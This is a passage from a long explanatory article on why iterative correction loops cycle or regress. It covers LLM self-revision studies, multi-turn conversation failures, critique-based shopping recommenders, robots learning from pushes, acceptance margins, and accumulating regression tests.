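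They then tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the temperature a little in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Adding a filter worked better. In each round, the model generated 25 answers, a program discarded any that had already failed, and the loop picked one of the rest at random. If nothing was left, it picked one of the original 25.

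An example shows why this can help. Suppose a model gives a favourite wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, the right answer 2 per cent of the time and other wrong answers 8 per cent of the time. A single new attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being right. Once the favourite has failed, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts avoids it is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$$

On average, a fifth of the remaining answers are right, so the chance of success in that round is about 19 per cent. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but the program now prevents the answer it gives most often from displacing the others.

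The filter improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and other questions, but the models still fell short of what the feedback should have allowed. In the example, filtering could never produce the right answer if its chance were zero instead of 2 per cent. The models always had the transcript in their prompts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. It does show that a program could make some use of the list of failed answers when the model, with the same list in its prompt, did not.

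### Leaning on earlier answers in conversation

A person who asks for changes one at a time builds up a conversation history. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal them turn by turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, models performed 39 per cent worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once.

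The researchers named several causes, including that models answer too early and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth.

They also tested whether repeating the user's requests would help. The scores below are averages over four tasks:

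| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A recap at the end recovered about half of the loss. In both the second and fourth rows, the last message contains every piece of the instruction. The main difference is that in the fourth row, this message follows a conversation that includes the model's earlier answers. That conversation seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 18.

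In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of those answers directly. They took finished conversations of the same kind, replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1.

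That average is small because gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results may have changed only because the model answered again. But on 40 conversations with Qwen3 14B, chosen mostly because they had gone badly, erasing the earlier answers helped much more than regenerating the final answer with the history intact.

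The effect also depended on the task. Erasing the earlier answers raised scores by 0.22 when the model had to call software functions and lowered them by 0.13 when it had to write code. In coding, an earlier answer may contain most of a working program, so erasing it could remove the current draft as well as the history. The word-count experiments kept the current draft, which may be one reason the results differ.

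Li and colleagues then erased one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, erasing an answer improved the result at 32 per cent of the positions, made no difference at 58 per cent and made it worse at 11 per cent. How recent an answer was barely predicted whether erasing it would help, so a simple rule such as "keep the last two exchanges" would probably throw away some useful answers and keep some harmful ones.

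In ordinary conversations, much of the transcript may not matter. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the replies while using about an eighth of the context. This was partly because 36 per cent of the users' messages made sense on their own. The study also found that mistakes and stylistic habits sometimes spread from one answer to the next.

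*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models fail because they misunderstand what the user means. Its remedy still uses earlier conversations, but condenses them. A program compares conversations that went well with ones that went badly and extracts short guidelines. A second model uses these guidelines to rewrite a vague request as an explicit one before it reaches the assistant.

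### Momentum in prompt optimizers

Prompt optimizers are correction loops that improve the instructions given to a model, and some of them use information from earlier rounds. TextGrad, released in 2024, treats a written critique like a gradient, which in numerical optimization indicates how to change a number to improve the result. It can also show the model revising the prompt earlier versions of it, an option its developers compare to momentum. REVOLVE, also from 2024, asks the model to consider how its outputs have changed over several rounds. Its developers reported better results than with TextGrad, but they compared whole methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of the history.

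In numerical optimization, momentum means repeating part of the previous change. For a letter that is $e_t$ words too long, let $v_t$ be the last change in length, $k$ the gain and $\beta$ the share of the last change that carries over:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - k e_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = e_t + v_{t+1}$$

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous change to each new one, so successive corrections in opposite directions partly cancel out. This raises the limit on the gain from 2 to $2(1+\beta)$, for any $\beta$ from 0 up to but not including 1. At a gain of 2.2, the swings would grow without momentum, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the errors are 40, −48, 13.6, 14.5, −16.9 and 4.6, and they shrink overall.

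The same memory harms a reviser that was already accurate. With a gain of 1 and half of each change carried over into the next, the errors run 40, 0, −20, −10, 5, 7.5, because the reviser repeats half of a cut it no longer needs. Whether this kind of history helps therefore depends on the reviser's gain.

Including old versions in the prompt doesn't perform this calculation. The model has to detect that two critiques call for opposite changes and then make a smaller change. It might do that, or it might copy one of the old versions.

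### A transcript or a constraint

A model with a transcript of its earlier attempts has information about what failed, but it can still repeat those attempts. The earlier guarantees for loops with memory depend on constraints that prevent repetition, so they don't apply to a loop that only has the rejected candidates in its prompt. The filter in *Feedback Friction* is a simple constraint, and later systems use stronger ones, such as tests that accumulate from round to round or a rule for returning to an earlier version.

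No published comparison cleanly separates the two. The filter experiment changed both the number of answers per round and the rule for choosing between them, and the experiments that deleted a transcript didn't replace it with a constraint.

A better experiment would start from drafts that a model has just repeated, on tasks where a program can check every demand. It would continue each run in five ways:

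1. with only the task, the current draft and its faults;
2. with the full transcript as well;
3. with unrelated text of the same length in place of the transcript;
4. with a short list of the failed drafts and their faults in place of the transcript;
5. with nothing extra in the prompt, but with a program that discards any draft that has already failed.

Every version would generate the same number of drafts per round, and the first four would pick one at random. The researchers would also run the fifth version with the transcript in the prompt. They would need tasks hard enough for the strongest models to fail, and they would measure final success as well as repetition. A model could easily get around a ban on identical text by moving a comma, so a second version of the filter should discard any draft that has the same faults as an earlier one.

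If the loops repeat because they lack information, the transcript and the short list should both work about as well as the filter. If the list works but the transcript doesn't, the information is useful but the full text of the old drafts interferes with it. If only the filter works, the information is in the prompt but the model doesn't use it to avoid repetition. If unrelated text helps as much as the transcript, the transcript helps only by changing the prompt enough to produce a different draft.

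## When a person gives the corrections

Some online shops let a customer answer a suggestion with a critique such as "like this, but cheaper". The customer is the critic, and the shop's program is the reviser, which replaces the suggested product with another from its catalogue. The program can apply earlier critiques as rules when it chooses the next product, so these systems can show how much a record of critiques helps when the reviser uses it.

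Contreras and Salamó, in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*, define a critique as a feature, a direction and a value. If the camera on the screen costs $300, "cheaper" becomes (price, <, $300). The oldest form of the method, standard critiquing, uses only the latest critique. In the version that Genc and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Improving Navigation in Critique Graphs*, analyse, the shop looks at all the products that satisfy the critique and shows the one most similar to the current product. If $d$ measures how much two products differ, the rule is

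$$y_{t+1} = \underset{y \text{ satisfies } c_t}{\arg\min}\; d(y_t, y)$$

This is a memoryless loop, and Genc and O'Sullivan show it cycling in a catalogue of five cameras. The shopper wants a Fujifilm camera with a high value for a feature labelled f4, which is probably the camera's memory.

| Camera | Make | f4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Olympus | 22 |
| B | Fujifilm | 10 |
| C | Fujifilm | 16 |
| D | Fujifilm | 16 |
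| E | Kodak | 32 |

The shopper starts with A and asks for a Fujifilm, so the program shows B. The shopper then asks for more of f4 and gets A or E, the cameras most like B. Another request for a Fujifilm leads back to B. Every critique is accurate and the program satisfies each one in turn, but the shopper never sees C or D, which would satisfy both.

Keeping both critiques breaks the cycle. Only C and D are Fujifilm cameras with more than 10 on f4, so the second critique would lead directly to one of them. The shopper could also end the cycle by stating both wishes at once, which researchers call a compound critique. *Dynamic Critiquing* reports that offering well-chosen compound critiques reduced the average number of rounds by up to 40 per cent.

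### Incremental critiquing

Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) observed in *Incremental Critiquing* that shopping systems did little or nothing to keep track of successive critiques, which wasted rounds and confused users. Their method stores each critique in a list and deletes any older critique that the new one contradicts. If a shopper asks for something under $300 and later asks for something more expensive than a $350 camera, the method deletes the first request.

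The program then scores every product by how well it fits the remaining critiques. A simple score is the share of those critiques that the product satisfies. After the two requests in the camera example, C and D score 1 and the other three score one half.

If no camera satisfies all five of a shopper's critiques, a program that ranks products can still offer one that satisfies four, while a strict filter would offer nothing. But ranking lacks the guarantee that version spaces provide, that every objection permanently removes at least one candidate. A rejected product can return if the program has deleted the critique that ruled it out, or if the product fits the other critiques well enough.

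Salem and Hong (2013), in *History-Aware Critiquing-Based Conversational Recommendation*, compared systems with and without a record of the user's earlier critiques. Standard critiquing, which keeps no record, took 58 rounds on average, more than most real shoppers would put up with. Incremental critiquing, which does keep a record, took far fewer.

Salem and Hong also tested whether using other customers' records can save rounds. An existing method, experience-based critiquing, looks for past shoppers who made similar critiques and suggests what those shoppers chose. It reduced the average from 58 rounds to 48. When they added it to incremental critiquing, though, sessions tended to be much longer. The method compares only the critiques, so someone who asks for a cheaper alternative to an Indian restaurant may get a French one.

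Salem and Hong's method also checks that the past shopper was looking at similar products. With the largest collection of past sessions, it needed fewer than 10 rounds. Its improvement over incremental critiquing was smaller, which suggests that using the shopper's own record had already eliminated many rounds.

*A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems* (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier online trial that shows how many rounds real shoppers need. Each of the 83 participants used two systems to look for a laptop they would be willing to buy from a catalogue of more than 400. One system kept a list of the shopper's critiques and resolved conflicts between them, as in incremental critiquing. The other kept a preferred value and a weight for each feature, and adjusted them whenever the shopper chose a compound critique.

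| Record | Average rounds when used first | Average rounds when used second |
|---|---|---|
| List of critiques | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Running summary | 8.9 | 8.7 |

The two systems didn't differ significantly overall. A short summary may therefore serve a shopper about as well as a full list, though the systems also generated their suggestions differently. Because both kept a record, the trial can't show how many rounds keeping one saved.

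### Whether to show a product again

A shop that keeps a record of its suggestions has to decide whether to repeat them. *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* (McSherry and Aha, 2007) describes this choice as a dilemma. If the system never repeats a product, a shopper who looks for cheaper alternatives and finds none may discover that the only acceptable product won't be shown again. If the system allows repeats, some suitable products may be impossible to reach by any series of critiques, like cameras C and D for the shopper who asked only about make and f4.

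Genc and O'Sullivan's solution, a new version of progressive critiquing, also deals with the unreachable products. They describe it as treating the critiques as constraints that apply together, and allowing a previous suggestion when there is nothing else to recommend.

Suppose a shopper sees a $300 camera with a 5× zoom and asks for something cheaper. The next camera costs $250 and has a 3× zoom, so the shopper asks for more zoom. If no other camera costs less than $300 and has more than a 3× zoom, the system returns to the $300 camera. The shopper can then infer that no cheaper camera has more than a 3× zoom. In standard critiquing, the system might return to the $300 camera while a better one remained unseen, so the shopper couldn't infer anything about the rest of the catalogue.

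McSherry and Aha found that the method worked best when users didn't critique features they were already happy with. A shopper content with a 3× zoom might ask for more just to see what is available. The program can't distinguish this from a real requirement, so the objection is unsound in version-space terms and may rule out the camera the shopper would have bought.

Genc and O'Sullivan give an example of how browsing can go wrong even without a record. A shopper likes camera B but wants to see the range of another feature, probably resolution. After a few requests for more or less of it, the shopper reaches C and D, and further requests only switch between those two. The shopper can get back to B only by critiquing a different feature.

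Their remedy stores no history. They treat the catalogue as a network, with a link wherever a critique of one product leads to another. They then add links until a shopper can get from any product to any other by critiquing any single feature. For a catalogue of 112 cameras with nine features, they needed to add 96 links to the existing 16,525. The new links guarantee only that a route exists, so a shopper who ignores them could still go back and forth between C and D, whereas a list of the cameras already seen would lead straight back to B.

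### A robot that learns from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. Under the usual method, impedance control, the arm acts like a spring, giving way when someone pushes it and returning to its planned path when they let go. If the arm is carrying the cup too high, the person has to keep pushing it down.

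Losey and colleagues instead had the robot use each push to estimate what the person wanted. They describe a path $\xi$ by its total score $\Phi(\xi)$ on features such as closeness to the table, and the person's objective by a weight for each feature. The robot starts with estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and plans the path $\xi_r$ with the highest value of $\hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. When the person pushes, the program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, treats the bent path $\xi_h$ as the one the person wanted, and updates the weights:

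$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the bent path keeps the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness rises, and the robot replans the rest of its movement. The estimate is the starting weights plus a running total of the corrections, so it resembles the integral term of a PID controller.

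A third kind of robot keeps the bent path but doesn't infer a reason for it, like a correction loop that keeps the edited draft and discards the critique. Losey and colleagues simulated such a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. Each push shifted part of the path, and the shifts added up slowly. The robot that updated its weights learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, and it needed fewer corrections and less effort. Inferring the reason also lets a robot apply a correction elsewhere, so if someone pushes it closer to one table, it will move closer to the next table too.

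In the first user study, ten people corrected a real robot arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower, and keeping it away from a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the robot that returned to its old path. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant thought that a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

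### A limit on the number of corrections

Losey and colleagues point out that the update rule closely matches one from coactive learning, in which a person improves a system's output and the system learns from the difference. The same reasoning can therefore apply to someone who edits letters, if a program can score the letters on a fixed list of features.

Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true weights, and let $\Delta_t$ be the features of the corrected output minus those of the proposed one. Start with all estimated weights at zero and set $\alpha = 1$. The system always proposes the best output according to its current weights, so the corrected version can't score higher by those weights. That means $\hat\theta_t \cdot \Delta_t \le 0$, and if no correction changes the features by more than a distance $D$, then

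$$\|\hat\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\hat\theta_t\|^2 + 2\,\hat\theta_t\cdot\Delta_t + \|\Delta_t\|^2 \le \|\hat\theta_t\|^2 + D^2$$

After $n$ corrections, the length of the estimate is therefore at most $D\sqrt{n}$. Now suppose that the person makes a correction only when it improves the output by at least $\varepsilon$ according to the true weights. Each correction then adds at least $\varepsilon$ to $\theta^* \cdot \hat\theta$, which gives

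$$n\varepsilon \le \theta^* \cdot \hat\theta \le \|\theta^*\|\,D\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le \left(\frac{\|\theta^*\|\,D}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

If $\|\theta^*\|$ and $D$ are both 1 and the person ignores any fault smaller than 0.2, the person will never need to make more than 25 corrections. This limit holds even if every correction is about a different letter, and it doesn't depend on the number of possible letters. A robot that returns to its old path has no such limit, because it will need the same push the next time it carries a cup.

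The proof makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: every correction is an improvement, the features capture everything the person cares about, and the person's wishes stay the same.

### Pushes that teach the wrong lesson

A person who pushes a robot's arm down may tilt the cup by accident. Suppose the robot's weights are 0 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for keeping the cup upright, and a push improves closeness by 0.4 but reduces uprightness by 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.3, so the robot now puts less weight on keeping the cup upright. The person then has to straighten the cup, and if that push also lifts the arm, it partly reverses the increase in the closeness weight.

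Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It can make corrections go back and forth because the robot has a memory. A robot that returned to its old path would also lose the accidental tilt.

They propose updating only the weight of the feature that changed most in each push. They compared the two rules in a simulation where the person tended to pull the cup too close to their own body. The person had to intervene in an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

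The second user study, with 12 people, gave more mixed results. Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo earlier corrections. When both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, the robot also learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the correct angle better but learned the right height less well. The two rules didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, so more accurate learning did not clearly save them any work.

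### Reading corrections as a sequence

Some corrections make sense only together. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves the bag in the right direction but squeezes or stretches it, and the second push, on the other arm, restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone may infer that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

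Li and colleagues score a whole series of $K$ corrections against each objective $\theta$ that the person might have:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \alpha^{K-t} R(\xi_t, \theta) - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{K} \|a_t\|^2$$

Here $R(\xi_t,\theta)$ is the value of the path after correction $t$, and $a_t$ is the force of the push. The first sum adds the value of every intermediate path, with less weight on earlier ones if $\alpha$ is below 1, and the second subtracts the person's effort. The program then compares this score with the best score that any series of $K$ corrections could achieve under the same objective. An objective is likely if the person's pushes were close to the best way of pursuing it.

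Nine people each corrected the arms in five trials, and the program had to identify their objective from three possibilities:

| How the program used the corrections | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Each one separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

The program that interpreted each push separately did no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time, even though it combined the evidence from all the pushes. So a complete record can be useless if the program incorrectly models how the entries relate to each other. In an easier online task with one simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could correct everything that was wrong.

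Similarly, someone editing a letter may delete a paragraph and then add one sentence that summarises it. On its own, the deletion suggests that the person doesn't want the subject mentioned at all.

### Vague and specific requests to a language model

A shopper's critique names a feature, but people often ask language models just to make something better. *Another Turn, Better Output?* compared vague and specific requests over 12 turns, using four models and 50 tasks in each of three areas (ideas, code and mathematics). A script repeated the same request every turn and gave the model only its previous output, not the original task.

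In mathematics, about 82 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right at the twelfth turn when the script repeatedly asked it to elaborate on each step. The figure was 44 per cent for "make it better", 34 per cent for "improve it" and at most 16 per cent for "refine it". Asking for an alternative method was also specific, but led to at most 22 per cent. Elaborating may help because it makes the model work through the faulty steps again, whereas a new method can introduce new errors.

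Claude Sonnet 4's first programs passed their tests up to 90 per cent of the time, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell almost to zero by the fourth turn. Part of that fall may have come from hiding the task from the models, since a model that can't see what a program is for may remove something essential. A person giving corrections would normally keep the task in the conversation.

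Specific requests also damaged qualities that nobody had asked to change. When the script kept asking Claude for faster code, another model's rating of how well the code suited the size of the problem fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10, and readability fell too. Requests for more novel ideas made the ideas less feasible. After vague requests, some of Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

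Small amounts of damage add up over a long exchange. If each revision spoils 2 per cent of the sentences nobody mentioned, about 22 per cent of them will be worse after 12 revisions. The person then has to use corrections to restore what was already right, as happened with the tilted cup. Conflict between turns was the largest class of failure in the earlier programming tests, which suggests that this problem is common.

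### Learning from a person's edits

A person can avoid some of this by editing the text directly. An edit shows exactly what they changed and gives some evidence that they accept the rest, but it doesn't show why they made the change. If someone replaces "Hi Sam!" with "Dear Sam", they may want all their letters to be formal, or they may not know Sam well.

The update rule for robots could learn from such edits if the program had features for formality and for how well the writer knows the reader, but a fixed list of features will often lack the one that matters. In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini build on the observation that people refine their criteria as they explore the options. Their system learns from a person's improvements to its suggestions. It sometimes also asks for a critique, which it can use to add a feature to its model.

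Language models can store preferences as text instead of in their weights. In 2024, Ge Gao and colleagues described a system that uses a model to turn a user's edits into a short description of what the user seems to prefer. For a new task, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the prompt. This reduced the editing needed for summaries and emails. However, GPT-4 simulated the user, with preferences the researchers had fixed in advance.

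### When people change their minds

The strongest evidence that memory helps comes from studies of people with fixed goals. Losey and colleagues and Li and colleagues told their participants what the robot should do, so nobody could change their mind partway through. The laptop shoppers could change their minds, but that trial didn't include a system without a record for comparison. If people construct their preferences during the exchange, a record of old corrections could steer the loop towards something they no longer want.

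Suppose a system keeps a running total of corrections, and a person asks ten times for shorter letters, each request subtracting 1 from a weight on length. If the person then starts to prefer longer letters, it takes ten requests to bring the weight back to zero and an eleventh to make it positive. A system without memory would respond to the first request for longer letters. In practice the total may not grow that large, because people stop asking once the letters are short enough.

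The system adapts faster if old corrections fade. If the total shrinks by a fifth before each new request, three requests for longer letters are enough to outweigh the ten for shorter ones. Li and colleagues' formula can similarly discount older corrections within a single task.

But fading also weakens wishes that haven't changed. A request made once and never repeated would keep only about 11 per cent of its weight after ten more rounds. People often stop repeating a request because the system has met it. Someone who asked for a letter to mention a deadline has no reason to ask again while the deadline is there. If the request fades and a later revision removes the deadline, the person has to ask again, and the loop begins a slow cycle of dropping and restoring the deadline.

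Incremental critiquing avoids this by keeping each critique, however old, until a newer one contradicts it. This works well when people announce a change of mind, for example by asking for a more expensive camera after asking for a cheaper one. But a shopper who gets a pay rise halfway through the search may never ask for something more expensive, and the program will go on favouring cheap cameras.

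## Which records and commitments stop the back and forth

A record of earlier rounds keeps a loop from going back only if some rule uses it to reject changes. The simplest rule compares each revision with the best version so far and discards the revision if it is worse. The loop has to store only that version and its score or list of faults. CyberCorrect's rollback works much the same way.

### Keeping the best version so far

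*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) uses this rule to repair mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. In each round, a model revises the best failed proof so far using the compiler's error messages. If the revision also fails, a model acting as judge picks whichever of the two proofs looks closer to success, and the next round starts from that proof.

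Even in successful runs, the judge rejected about half of the revisions. Some of these runs ended with a revision made straight after a comparison. In 39.5 per cent of those cases, the judge had just rejected a newer proof, and the final revision started from the older one. A loop that always continued from its latest draft would have discarded the older proof.

When the researchers replaced the judge with a random choice, the share of theorems proved fell only from 59.28 to 57.16 per cent. But the random version still kept the older proof some of the time, so this drop measures the benefit of choosing well and leaves out the benefit of being able to go back. The judge also saved more computation than it used, because its comparisons were short and they reduced the number of proofs that the general-purpose model had to write or revise from 10.08 to 6.54 per theorem.

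The kept version never gets worse if the scores are exact, but if they are noisy, the loop tends to keep a draft that scored well by luck. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model rewrites a problem's description so that a solver can finish it faster, and the system keeps every version that sets a new speed record. At the end, it retests all the record holders on fresh cases and returns the best.

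### Requiring a minimum gain

A loop that accepts every improvement can keep making trivial ones. An acceptance margin requires each change to raise the score by at least some amount $d$. The margin filters out small gains, much as a dead band filters out small faults.

The margin limits how often the output can change. Let $s_0$ be the first stored score and $s_n$ the score after $n$ accepted changes, on a scale from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$. Each change adds at least $d$, so

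$$s_{\min} + nd \;\le\; s_0 + nd \;\le\; s_n \;\le\; s_{\max}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n \le \frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{d}$$

If each accepted revision must raise a letter's score by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the letter can change at most 20 times. The loop may still propose revisions forever, so it also needs a stopping rule, such as ending after three rejected revisions in a row.

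The proof uses only the stored numbers, so it holds even if the critic's scores are inaccurate. But the loop has to compare each new draft's score with the score on record. If it scores the old draft again every round, random errors can put draft A ahead in one round and draft B ahead in the next. Storing the score also has a drawback, because a draft that deserves 7 but once got 9 will block every draft that scores below 9.5.

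In machine-learning competitions, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see how they score on the same hidden data, so they can end up fitting the quirks of that data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a margin to solve this problem. A team sees a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise sees the old score again. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, a team can see only about 100 improvements, however often it submits.

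Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard reports a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set step, which limits how much the team can learn about the hidden data. They proved that, for $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden examples, a suitable step keeps the leaderboard's error to the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. A correction loop that revises against the same scorer for many rounds similarly risks improving its score without improving the output.

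*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that rounding can replace the margin. If a critic gives whole points out of 25, as in the acronym example, the best score can rise at most 25 times. COMMIT wouldn't have replaced CLoCK under this rule, because both scored 21.

### When the judge's preferences run in a circle

The limit on changes disappears if the critic compares drafts instead of scoring them and its preferences are circular. Suppose it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each by a clear margin. If scores could represent these preferences, they would have to satisfy

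$$s_B \ge s_A + d, \qquad s_C \ge s_B + d, \qquad s_A \ge s_C + d$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 \ge 3d$, which is impossible for a positive margin $d$. No such scores exist, so no quantity is used up as the loop repeats, and it can accept changes forever.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten reviewers rank ten drafts in rotation: the first ranks them 1 to 10, the second 2 to 10 and then 1, and so on. Nine reviewers then prefer draft 1 to draft 2, nine prefer draft 2 to draft 3, and so on, and nine prefer draft 10 to draft 1. The loop could go through all ten drafts with 90 per cent support for every step.

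One way to stop the back and forth is to have the critic score each draft separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that pairwise rankings can be circular, but judgments based on the average or most likely score can't. Asking models to reason before comparing two texts made their verdicts more accurate but their preferences more circular.

Scoring each draft separately also ends the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose rankings of three press releases left no majority winner. If each reviewer gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, every draft gets 3 points. No draft beats another by the required margin, so the group keeps its current draft.

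But pairwise comparisons often match human ratings well, so they may be worth keeping. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of chatbots, then fitted one score per chatbot so that the differences between scores best predicted the results. The resulting ranking agreed slightly better with people's votes than one based on comparisons with a single fixed chatbot (a correlation of 96.4 instead of 95.0 per cent). A loop could use the same method at the end to choose among its stored drafts, which would take 45 comparisons for ten drafts. The method is less suitable for deciding whether to accept changes along the way, because each new draft can shift all the fitted scores.

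### Tests that accumulate

An output can improve overall while losing something that worked before. Programmers guard against this with regression tests. When they fix a bug, they add a test for it, and every later version has to pass that test and all the earlier ones.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) applied the idea to video streaming, where a player has to keep choosing a picture quality that the connection can carry. The system contains five existing methods for making this choice and a short list of rules that selects among them. When a new kind of network appears, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the rules, and a simulator tests the rewrite on every network seen so far. The system accepts the rewrite only if the average score rises by at least 0.01 and no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its previous best.

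Comparing each rewrite with the highest score so far prevents drift. If each rewrite were allowed to score 0.01 lower than the version before it, ten rewrites could lower the score by 0.1 without failing a test.

After four new networks arrived, the average score over all nine sets of network data had risen from 1.43 to 1.79. The average for the five original sets had barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. Only 12 of the 40 rewrites passed.

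The same tests can also stop progress. He and Liu tried a small neural network in place of the written rules. Each of its 24 retrained versions did better on the newest network but worse on an older one, so the tests blocked them all and the average stayed at 1.496. Without the tests, the average reached 1.518, but performance on the original networks dropped. Retraining changes the whole neural network at once, whereas a new rule can be added without changing the old ones. Someone editing a letter that must keep passing earlier tests would probably also do better to revise one paragraph at a time.

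Useful changes were sometimes too small to meet the margin. In one run, four rewrites in a row improved only one network, which raised the average by too little. The model later combined that improvement with changes for two other networks, and the combination passed.

Testing everything in every round can take a long time. A round of tests took He and Liu about 40 seconds because they had built a fast simulator, and they estimate that it would have taken 4.6 hours on the ordinary one.

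### Security lost during code refinement

Accumulated tests protect only what they measure. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied how a program's security changes as a model keeps refining it. In each of 96 runs, GPT-4o made ten rounds of changes in response to requests such as adding features or making the code faster. In 43.7 per cent of the runs, a scanner for known vulnerabilities found more of them at the end than at the start. When the requests were to improve security, the figure was still 28.6 per cent.

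Scanners also miss some losses. When a user asked for simpler code, the model deleted a function that checked what people typed in. The scanner reported nothing, because the remaining code didn't match any known vulnerability.

Chen and colleagues' system looks for safeguards of this kind in every round and turns them into fixed constraints, which they call anchors. A new version has to pass the program's tests, add no serious vulnerabilities that the scanner can detect, stay within a limit on lines added and deleted, and keep the most important anchors. If the version fails, the model tries again with a written explanation of the failure. If it runs out of tries, the program stays as it was.

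The researchers compared this system with simpler protections, using GPT-5 Nano to write the code. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions for security problems beyond the scanner's reach:

| Protection | Runs that ended with more hidden problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 10.4% |
| Scanner only | 20.8% |
| Tests only | 22.9% |
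| Tests and scanner | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner led to more bad runs because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. The evidence for any increase is weak. The percentages fit 96 runs per method, which would mean about 20 bad runs with the scanner and 12 without protection, and chance could explain that gap. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall to about 2 bad runs with the full system.

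Because of this protection, the full system completed only 77 per cent of the requested changes, while the unprotected loop, which accepts everything, completed them all. There are no reported results on hidden problems for the experiments that removed one part at a time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the anchors.

### Lists of what not to try again

Tabu search, which Fred Glover introduced in 1986, keeps a list of forbidden solutions. At each step, it moves to the best neighbouring solution that isn't on the list, even if that solution is worse than the current one. It can therefore leave a solution that no single change improves, and the list prevents it from returning immediately, even when the earlier solution looks better.

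If the loop can't repeat any of its last $L$ outputs, any cycle must contain more than $L$ outputs. Banning every past output permanently rules out cycles, but it can leave the loop with no allowed next output.

Listing recent changes instead of whole outputs is often enough. In the email example, a rule against reversing the last edit would end the cycle. A ban on a change also excludes drafts that nobody has tried, so tabu searches usually lift the ban for a draft that would be better than any so far.

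Lists of banned drafts and lists of banned reversals are both harder to use with text. A reviser can get around a ban on an exact draft by making a trivial edit, and enforcing a ban on reversals requires recognising the same reversal in different words. The best evidence for such bans in language model loops comes from the earlier filter experiment, where most answers were short enough for a program to compare.

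### Written lessons

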